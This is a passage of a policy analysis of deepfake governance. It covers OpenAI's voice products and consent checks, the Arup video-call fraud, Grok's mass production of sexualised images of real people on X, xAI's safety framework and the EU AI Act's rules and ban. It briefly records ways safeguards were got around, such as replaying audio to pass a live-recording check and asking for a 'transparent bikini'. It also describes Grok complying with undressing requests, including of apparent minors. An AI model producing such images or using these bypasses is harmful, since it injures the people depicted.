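This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts the testers made or how they decided that a voice was too close to a real one. It had given more detail two years earlier in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which also contained the voice persuasion experiment. The system card disclosed that the model had, in rare cases, unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and reported that in internal tests a classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice.

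Unlike the Sora 2 card, the GPT-Live card has a section on the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch and concluded that neither GPT-Live model, working alone, could plausibly be High in any of the three tracked categories. When a GPT-Live model passes a difficult question to a stronger model, the stronger model's safeguards apply. OpenAI therefore used its tier procedure for a voice product, but only to assess the model's knowledge and capabilities in those categories, not how well it could impersonate someone.

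OpenAI released a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, in October. A Russian-language summary of its card, kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, reports worse results on sensitive content, users' mental health, emotional reliance and violence. It reports no significant danger in the three tracked categories and does not mention impersonation.

OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, with support for phone calls. Outside ChatGPT, companies are no longer limited to the preset voices. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) directs those that want a custom voice to OpenAI's sales team, and companies that OpenAI considers eligible can have one made from a short recording. A fraudster would need the same combination, a cloned voice and a model that can hold a phone conversation, to automate calls to a victim's relatives. Preventing that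 use depends on the quality of the eligibility and consent checks.

### What consent checks catch

OpenAI requires two recordings for a custom voice: a sample to copy and, according to its developer guide *Text to speech*, one of the speaker reading a set consent phrase. For its own service, Microsoft asks for a similar recording in which the speaker states their name and the name of the company that will use the voice.

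A spoken consent statement is harder to fake than a ticked box because a fraudster is unlikely to find an old recording of the victim saying those exact words. The service can also compare the two recordings to check that they come from the same person. But someone could clone the victim's voice using a service with weaker checks, make the clone read the consent phrase, and submit the result. Whether that works depends on how well the service receiving it detects generated speech. OpenAI also limits which customers can apply, which helps because a company with a sales contract is easier to trace than an anonymous account.

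Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. At four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify), its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. They only had to confirm that they had the right to use the voice.

The other two companies made it harder to clone a voice without consent. Descript required the speaker to read a consent statement and built the clone from that recording. Resemble AI required audio recorded live for a user's first quick clone, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording through a computer's speakers. Four of the six companies asked for no more than a name or an email address to open an account.

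The study is more than a year old, and the companies may have changed their checks since. It also covered only six companies and none of the free models that people can run at home. Even so, its findings make it hard to argue that withholding Voice Engine kept criminals from cloning voices. Withholding it still had some value because OpenAI avoided becoming another supplier, especially since its brand and user base would have brought cloning to many more people.

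### The Arup fraud, step by step

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in January 2024, before OpenAI had announced either Voice Engine or Sora. Criminals stole HK$200 million, about $25 million, from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. Hong Kong police described the case the following month, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The fraud had five main steps:

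1. An employee in the finance department received a message that seemed to come from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam.
2. The employee joined a video call and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, which the police believed the criminals had made from existing videos of the staff.
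3. The people on screen asked the employee to introduce himself, gave instructions, and ended the call abruptly. The criminals kept in touch afterwards by message, email and further calls.
4. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.
5. About a week later he checked with head office and discovered the fraud.

The first message was ordinary phishing and had not worked on its own. Synthetic media was essential to the second step, in which seeing several familiar faces persuaded the employee to set aside a correct suspicion. The criminals may also have used synthetic media in the later video calls, but they didn't need it to send messages and emails.

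The fourth step depended on how Arup made payments. Public accounts do not describe the firm's approval rules in detail, but the rules evidently allowed 15 payments, averaging about $1.7 million, on instructions sent through channels the criminals controlled. Requiring staff to call the chief financial officer back on a known number before paying a new account would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the video was. The fifth step supports this, because a check with head office was enough to expose the fraud. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later described the case as "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that nobody had broken into the firm's systems.

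The deepfake made an ordinary weakness in payment rules very expensive. Such rules have always relied partly on staff recognising their superiors, and most firms in early 2024 had little reason to think that a group video call could be fake. Because the weakness is in the payment rules, a bank or employer can reduce this risk without help from AI developers, an option that the victim of a sexual deepfake does not have.

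The case would probably also fall outside Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, because the police account suggests that the main call was largely pre-recorded.

### How these restrictions differ from a tier

The table compares four of OpenAI's restrictions with its High tier for cybersecurity.

| Restriction | What triggered it | What happened to it | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photographs of real people in Sora (2025) | OpenAI's judgement before launch | OpenAI lifted it by March 2026 | None |
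| No videos of King in Sora (2025) | A complaint from his estate | Lapsed with the product | None |
| No public access to Voice Engine (2024) | OpenAI's concern about misuse | OpenAI now offers custom voices to eligible customers | None |
| Preset voices for GPT-Live in ChatGPT (2026) | Product design | In force at launch | None |
| High safeguards for cybersecurity (2026) | A model that might meet a published definition | In force | Yes |

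OpenAI alone could reverse any of these limits, including the tier. It had to change a product rule to allow photographs in Sora, but before it releases a model that it treats as High, its leaders must judge the safeguards sufficient under a published framework.

The case for product rules is that they can keep up with what users do. OpenAI describes its approach to Sora 2 as iterative and warns in the system card that particular safeguards may change. It paused videos of King 16 days after launch, but took 16 months to replace the first version of its Preparedness Framework with the second. A rule can also be far more specific than a tier. No capability threshold could have identified King's likeness as a problem, because Sora could animate him no better than anyone else. The videos were harmful because of who he was and how users depicted him.

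Speed also makes it easy to loosen a rule. OpenAI told users about its new policy on photographs, but its framework did not require it to, and it published no new test showing that the old ban had become unnecessary. It may have had good evidence from six months of use, but people whose photographs someone else uploaded had no way of knowing whether it did, and no standard to which they could hold the company.

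A tier would not have guaranteed much more permanence, since OpenAI removed the entire persuasion category in one revision of its safety framework. But that revision left a public record of the old thresholds and the company's stated reasons, which critics could use to challenge the decision. OpenAI could still change its product rules quickly and publish a similar record for them, stating what evidence led it to impose a limit and what evidence would be enough to lift it.

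## Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Researchers estimate that it made between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, most of them of women and some of children. xAI had a frontier safety framework in force at the time, but its numerical thresholds concerned weapons knowledge and dishonesty. The authorities that responded relied on laws outside that framework.

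### How the images spread

xAI already allowed sexual content before December. In August 2025 it introduced a "spicy mode" that could produce adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. The December abuse took place mainly on X, where Grok has its own account. A user would reply to someone else's photograph, tag the account and type a request such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it.

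Such requests became more common during December. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged 12 to 16, though a chatbot's text is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew. X added a photo-editing feature the next day, according to Newswav, and on December 31 Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

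Few of the people making requests were editing their own pictures. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and found that 95% were replies, nearly all by someone other than the original poster. In one thread, a teenager had asked for a harmless picture of herself. Other users then asked for sexual and degrading versions, and Grok complied.

Earlier undressing tools required an abuser to upload a photograph to a separate app, download the result and share it himself. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher quoted in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, called Grok "a one-stop shop", because the abuser could be sure the victim would see the image in her own replies. X's existing protections did not suit this kind of abuse, because the company matched uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a picture Grok has just made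 has no fingerprint on file.

Musk responded on January 3 that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. Three days later, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Fortune (2026) reported that users could still get sexualised images that day by asking for a "transparent bikini".

### Restrictions and retests

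X introduced two main restrictions in January. Sources differ by a day on the date of each.

| Date | Restriction on X | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 8–9 | Only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's account | Subscribers could still make sexualised images |
| January 14–15 | No images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis | Users could get leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, and sexual images from Grok's own app and website |

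The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images but did not remove Grok's ability to make them. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that X had turned the restriction into a source of revenue. Charging for access may deter some abusers, since a payment is easier to trace than an anonymous account, but it does not protect people from abusers who pay.

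X's filters improved. In late December, about half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By January 13–14, the share had fallen below 10%. X announced its second restriction at around that time, so it had probably begun filtering earlier. A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in more modest swimwear.

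The scope of the second restriction is less clear. Conger and colleagues quoted X as saying that nobody could use Grok's account to make such images. Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*, drawing on AP, reported that X would block them only in places where they were illegal. X may have intended different rules for different parts of the product. If the narrower version was right, a woman's protection depended on the law where the user was.

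The restrictions on X did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some images appeared to show minors, and the group reported them to French regulators and a French organisation that handles child abuse material. The brief does not explain how the group chose the conversations, so this finding shows what Grok could produce but not how often people used it to make such content.

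Dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok.com in June, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, which suggests that the filters still had weaknesses, although the images themselves could have been old ones that xAI had failed to remove.

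### How many images there were

Three groups counted images from Grok's account on X. None of them counted what people made privately in the app or on the website.

| Count | Images examined | Period | Method | Sexualised images | Images of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | Google's Gemini model, with a manual check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 30 in minimal attire |
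| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Two AI models, with some manual review | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, showed women | No separate estimate |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29 – January 8 | Random sample; AI-assisted analysis | 65%, or 3.0 million | 101, or about 23,000 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, produced the most widely quoted estimate. It found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It estimated that Grok had made about 2.98 million sexualised images of adults and 23,338 that appeared to show children.

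Conger and colleagues report no margin of error for either large estimate, but a reader can calculate the sampling error for CCDH's. If its sample was random, the total is accurate to within about 31,000 images, or 1%. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These ranges reflect only sampling error, not mistakes in judging someone's age or whether a picture was sexual.

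It is also unclear how much of the analysis people did themselves. The Decoder reproduces a table that describes it as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both descriptions could be true if people checked what a model had flagged.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more for interpreting its estimates than the sampling error does. It counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture like the one Musk shared of himself would count. The researchers could not tell from a picture whether the person in it had agreed, so the estimates do not measure non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The many requests made under strangers'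 photographs suggest that a large share of the people shown had not agreed.

The figures for children also need careful reading. Bouchaud found that about 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that includes harmless pictures and some 18-year-old adults. Only 30 of the 20,000 images showed girls or very young women in minimal attire. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, but it sampled a later period and used a broader definition. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate of sexualised images as a legal classification. Even so, CCDH's sample is strong evidence that Grok made thousands of sexualised images of children. X had not removed 29% of the 101 by January 15.

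Hourly counts vary a lot. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour during one 24-hour period, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). A WIRED article reproduced by the AI Incident Database used Oh's data to report more than 1,500 harmful images an hour. CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour. The counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions, so they do not show a trend.

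There does not seem to be an independent academic count of the sexualised images of real people that Grok has produced. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses Grok as a case study but relies on news coverage. The paper maps the technologies behind this kind of abuse, from training data to payment processors.

A later figure from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, is weaker evidence than any of these counts. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that the company reviewed 1,760 news stories from the first half of 2026 and found 821 attacks involving about 3.46 million files. The company linked Grok to 87% of the files it could count and attribute to a tool. A single attack can involve millions of files, so this figure does not support the article's headline, which links Grok to most of the attacks.

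The 87% may also be derived from CCDH's estimate. If it applied to all 3.46 million files, Grok's share would be 3.01 million, almost exactly CCDH's total. Resemble AI counted what the press had reported, and the press had widely reported CCDH's figure, so the company's number should not be treated as independent confirmation.

### xAI's framework before and after

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, which xAI (2025) intended only for future models and promised to update within three months. The update took six. It then revised the document on December 30, the day before Musk posted his bikini picture, and again in June 2026.

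| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control | CBRN threats; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | California's legal definition: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds | No figure |
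| Numerical limits for release | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonest less than half the time on a set test | The same | None published |

The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), was in force during the nine days in which Grok posted more than 4.4 million images. The August version, in force when the earlier requests were made, had the same two numerical limits. Neither limit could have applied, because undressing people in images requires neither knowledge of virology nor dishonesty. xAI also promised stronger safeguards against requests for mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks, but those categories don't include requests to put a woman in a bikini.

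The closest commitment was xAI's basic refusal policy. The company said it trained its models to decline requests showing clear intent to commit crimes that posed a risk of severe harm to others. A request for a sexual image of a child plainly fits. A request to undress an adult might fit too in Britain, where the regulator Ofcom said it is illegal to create such images without consent, in a statement carried by Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. But xAI set no minimum refusal rate for these requests, and it described filters only for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

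xAI could also have used its incident procedure. On learning of an imminent threat of a "significantly harmful event", it might revoke the accounts involved, and it might shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially more likely. The framework does not define a significantly harmful event, so xAI could have treated the flood of images as one. It had promised only that it "may" take these steps.

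The company had presented Grok's public account as a safety advantage, writing in its framework that it monitored people's interactions with Grok on X and responded rapidly to the kinds of risk the framework covered. This abuse was unusually easy to see because Grok published the images, yet X took eight or nine days after Musk's post to impose its first restriction.

Critics had attacked xAI's thresholds before the episode. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the dishonesty test in the August version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The criticism concerned far graver dangers than deepfakes, but it shows that a numerical limit does not make a framework demanding.

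The June 2026 version, also called the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2026), adds harmful manipulation as a fourth risk area but has no section on how xAI addresses it, as it does for the other three. xAI refers to risk tiers without publishing them. xAI also removed the two numerical limits, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a release decision.

Two additions are more relevant to what happened on X. xAI may now re-evaluate a model after a serious incident, or when the model's use or integration into xAI's systems materially increases risk. Building Grok into X's reply threads would be a good example. But re-evaluation is optional, and none of the four main risk areas covers NCII, though xAI says it may assess other risks where relevant.

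xAI attributes the four areas to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not mention the image episode, and nothing in the text suggests that the episode prompted these changes. The company had signed the code's safety chapter, and AI Forensics reads this as a commitment to also identify risks from NCII and child sexual abuse material.

In the same period, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index grades companies across six areas, so the drop does not reflect the images alone.

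### Which authorities acted

Governments responded within days, mostly under laws on online platforms and illegal images.

| Authority | Action in January 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| France | Opened an investigation into sexual deepfakes made with Grok (January 2) | Reports name no statute |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X (January 12) | Online Safety Act |
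| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok (January 12) | Reports name no statute |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI (January 14) | Reports name no statute |
| European Commission | Opened a formal investigation into X (January 26) | Digital Services Act |

The Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation is the most relevant to frontier frameworks because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. According to Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*, the Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before deploying Grok's features.

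That duty resembles a developer's tests before release, but it is triggered by a new feature that critically changes a platform's risks rather than by a model's capability. A fairly ordinary image model can therefore require an assessment if the platform lets it reply to millions of strangers. According to AI Forensics, X had identified generative AI as a significant source of risk in its earlier reports under the Act but did not name Grok.

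The Commission proceeded against X despite the platform's restrictions. An official quoted in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026) said X had not taken effective measures to reduce the risk. The same article reports that X introduced its second restriction under pressure from European regulators, so the threat of enforcement appears to have had some effect before any regulator reached a decision.

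By December the Commission's investigation had still not produced a result, and Vergnolle described it as a critical test of the Act. The Commission had separately fined X €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate access to data for researchers, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for correcting violations of the Act, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported, but this did not end the Grok investigation.

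The Act covers X, but in January it did not cover Grok's separate website and apps. AI Forensics warned that pressure on X could leave the same abilities available elsewhere, and its own tests found roughly that.

In Britain, Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). California's investigation targets xAI, Grok's developer. In its article on the first half of 2026, Tom's Guide mentioned California's investigation and the scrutiny in Britain but reported no penalty in either place.

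The federal response in the United States was weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on January 19 that Grok kept operating there with limited government intervention. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether a picture of someone in a bikini was explicit enough to be illegal. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), called the specifics of American law "pretty murky". The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images that victims report, but this helps only after someone has posted them.

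SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, estimated in a filing for its stock market listing that it might have to pay more than €460 million over legal risks connected with Grok, according to Clubic. The estimate suggests that a developer can face ordinary legal liability for a harm its safety framework does not mention.

### Would a risk tier have prevented it?

The episode can be read as exposing a gap in frontier frameworks. xAI had a document about significant risks from its models, but none of its thresholds covered the most visible harm a Grok model had caused. If xAI had listed NCII as a tracked risk, it would have had to test the editing feature before release, and a few dozen obvious prompts would have revealed the problem. Outsiders could also have held the company to a published threshold. The scale of the abuse makes it harder to dismiss such harm as a collection of minor cases.

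The other reading is that xAI left out ordinary product safeguards. AI Forensics notes that plain requests worked, so users did not have to get around any protection. The Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, found in *Grok'd* that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated prompts. It argues that blocking key phrases could have quickly curbed the abuse. X's later filters support this view, since they cut the share of images showing minimal attire from about half to under 10% without a new scientific method or a risk tier.

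xAI had also chosen to be more permissive than its rivals. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University quoted by Dazed, said that Musk and X had deliberately built a chatbot with fewer guardrails and called the result "misogyny by design". OpenAI, by contrast, had launched Sora 2 three months earlier with a ban on uploading photographs of realistic people. A developer without any special research on deepfakes could have copied that rule.

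Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Indicator, a publication about online deception, called the Grok episode "the new normal", not an aberration. Other developers' safeguards were evidently better than Grok's but incomplete, and their chatbots did not automatically post the results under a victim's photograph.

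This is a serious problem for the first reading. A tier based on capability would have put Grok and its rivals at the same level, even though Grok differed in being built into a social network and having weak filters. A tier might still have required xAI to fix those filters, but only if xAI had set a strict standard. A company willing to release a model that is dishonest in almost half of its test answers could have set an equally lenient limit for sexual images.

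The second reading explains the cause of the episode better. But xAI's own choice of safeguards was the problem, so this reading doesn't show that developers can be left to choose theirs. A risk tier was unnecessary, but an enforceable duty to check the feature before release would have helped. That duty could apply regardless of the model's capabilities and cover both the platform and the separate app.

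The Digital Services Act already imposed part of that duty in Europe. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of existing rules, and the question remains open even as an EU ban on AI undressing tools takes effect. If X skipped a required assessment, another category in a voluntary framework would probably have made little difference. The case for naming this harm explicitly and setting a public standard for it would be stronger if X assessed Grok's features and judged the risk acceptable.

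## The European Union's systemic risks, labelling duties and ban

The European Union's AI Act applies to synthetic media in three ways. Its systemic-risk rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, much as a frontier safety framework does. Article 50 requires developers to mark generated files and some users to disclose deepfakes. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material. These rules apply independently, so one image generator can be subject to all three.

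The Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the product built on it, including its interface and filters. The systemic-risk rules apply to models, while Article 50 and the ban apply to systems. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model or system and offers it in the EU, and a deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system.

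### Which models count

The systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its number of users and the kinds of material it produces.

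An image or video generator can be a general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it could generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold for presuming systemic risk is a hundred times higher, so a specialised image generator trained with 10²⁴ operations would count as general-purpose but fall below that threshold, however realistic its pictures were.

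A generator built into a large language model is more likely to qualify, because the computing power used to train the whole model counts. Two companies could therefore sell equally convincing image generators but have different duties because one built its generator into a larger model. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a generator qualifies.

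Training compute is a rough but reasonable guide to whether a model might help with a cyberattack, since larger models tend to reason better. It is less suited to judging deepfake risk, because a convincing deepfake depends more on a good likeness than on the model's reasoning. The Commission could address this by designating a popular image generator as posing systemic risk because of its reach.

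### The four risks that signatories must assess

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting gave two language models, OpenAI's o3 and a Claude 4 model from Anthropic, as examples of what the chapter covers.

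According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

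This definition covers more synthetic media than Google DeepMind's critical capability level does. The Code gives particular attention to multi-turn conversations but, unlike Google, does not require interaction with the model. A campaign that deceives voters with a faked video of a candidate could therefore count. Using a cloned voice to defraud one family would not, because the target is too small, and NCII does not fit the definition either.

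The Code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for each specified risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a risk tier for any part of the deepfake problem. In its compliance document, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no levels, which appears to fall short of the Code's provision. The industry has not yet settled on a method. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce used part of its third meeting to discuss how to identify manipulation scenarios.

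The Code also requires signatories to list other possible systemic risks, based on five broad types that ALLAI (2025) summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The appendix names NCII and child sexual abuse material among its examples. A signatory must therefore consider them, but it can conclude that they are not systemic risks of its model and do nothing more about them.

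Under the AI Act, the company has a good argument that using AI to undress someone in a photograph is not a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and this abuse does not require such a model. A campaigner could answer that an advanced model makes the abuse quicker, more realistic and available to far more people. The definition leaves room for that argument, but the company makes the first assessment and has an interest in identifying few systemic risks.

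### How the drafts narrowed the list

The European Commission described systemic risk quite broadly before the Code was finished. Its question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), listed harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale as examples, alongside loss of control and help with weapons. The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, also included both, with large-scale disinformation under persuasion and manipulation and large-scale discrimination as a separate risk.

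By the time the European Commission published its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March, the drafters had cut the compulsory list to the four risks that remain. They moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list, which was optional for companies. The draft's requirements for the remaining risks were still extensive, with 16 commitments that applied only to providers of systemic-risk models.

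Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected in a letter that month that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to democracy and fundamental rights, although Parliament and the member states had agreed on a law that covered them. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process because it thought the Code did too little to protect reliable information.

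The final version partly met these objections. Signatories must now identify other systemic risks, whereas the third draft only invited them to consider some. But the compulsory list still contains only the four specified risks, and disinformation was not restored to it by name. A company must examine faked political videos that are part of a strategic campaign of manipulation, but whether it examines videos that are merely false and widespread depends largely on its own judgement.

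### Marks and labels under Article 50

Article 50 sets no threshold for capability or harm. A provider whose system generates synthetic images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. The mark can be a watermark or signed metadata.

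Deployers have a separate duty to tell people when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. The Act's definition includes convincing fakes of objects, places and events as well as people, so it would cover the Sora clip of an invented official destroying ballots. For an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose this without spoiling the work, such as in a film's credits.

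The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so an advertising agency has to disclose a deepfake but a teenager who makes one of a teacher at home does not. Fraudsters will ignore the duty. Disclosure therefore works best for organisations with a reputation to protect, which are also the least likely to use deepfakes to cheat people. The provider's mark is more useful against deliberate deception because it is in the file whatever the user intends, unless someone removes it.

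These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to introduce the marks, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. All of Article 50 is now in force, including for older generators.

On June 10, the Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling. Independent experts wrote it, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It is separate from the general-purpose Code and covers both providers and deployers. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the voluntary code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. But following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so a regulator can still find a signatory's marks too weak.

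According to Jones Day, the marking code addresses deception and loss of trust in public information. Labels can reduce those harms but do little for victims of NCII, and this limitation was one of the main arguments for going further than Article 50.

### What the ban says

The ban came late in the legislative process and was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament included a similar one at the same time. Two months earlier, Grok's sexualised images of real people had caused an international outcry.

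AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, supported the addition. It argued that existing law, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly covered how platforms spread such material, not how people make it (AlgorithmWatch, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, as saying that nudification apps affect real people, "overwhelmingly women", and exist to humiliate and degrade them.

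The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it includes a cloned voice in a fake sexual recording. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

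For providers, the law applies the ban in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make the forbidden material. A typical nudify app belongs here unless it can reliably obtain and prove the consent of the person in the picture.
- The system has other purposes, but the forbidden material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that does not require significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Such safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from others.

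A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so producing it accidentally is not a violation. Because the Omnibus left the definition of a deployer unchanged, a schoolboy who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph for his own amusement also seems to fall outside this part of the ban, although the site he uses is covered. He may still be guilty of a crime under national law, which the ban leaves in place.

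The ban on intimate imagery does not cover invented people, cartoons, or medical images made with consent. It also permits edits to an existing intimate image that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual act shown, such as adjusting the brightness or replacing the background. The ban on child sexual abuse material allows legitimate police work and tests of whether a system's safeguards hold.

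The largest exclusion is for partial nudity that exposes no intimate parts. The recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, list these parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban therefore does not cover a realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini unless it also depicts sexually explicit activity. The images that led to the ban included fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Many of the pictures that researchers counted as sexualised or showing minimal attire during the Grok episode would be legal under this rule, although pictures of someone in a "transparent bikini" probably would not be.

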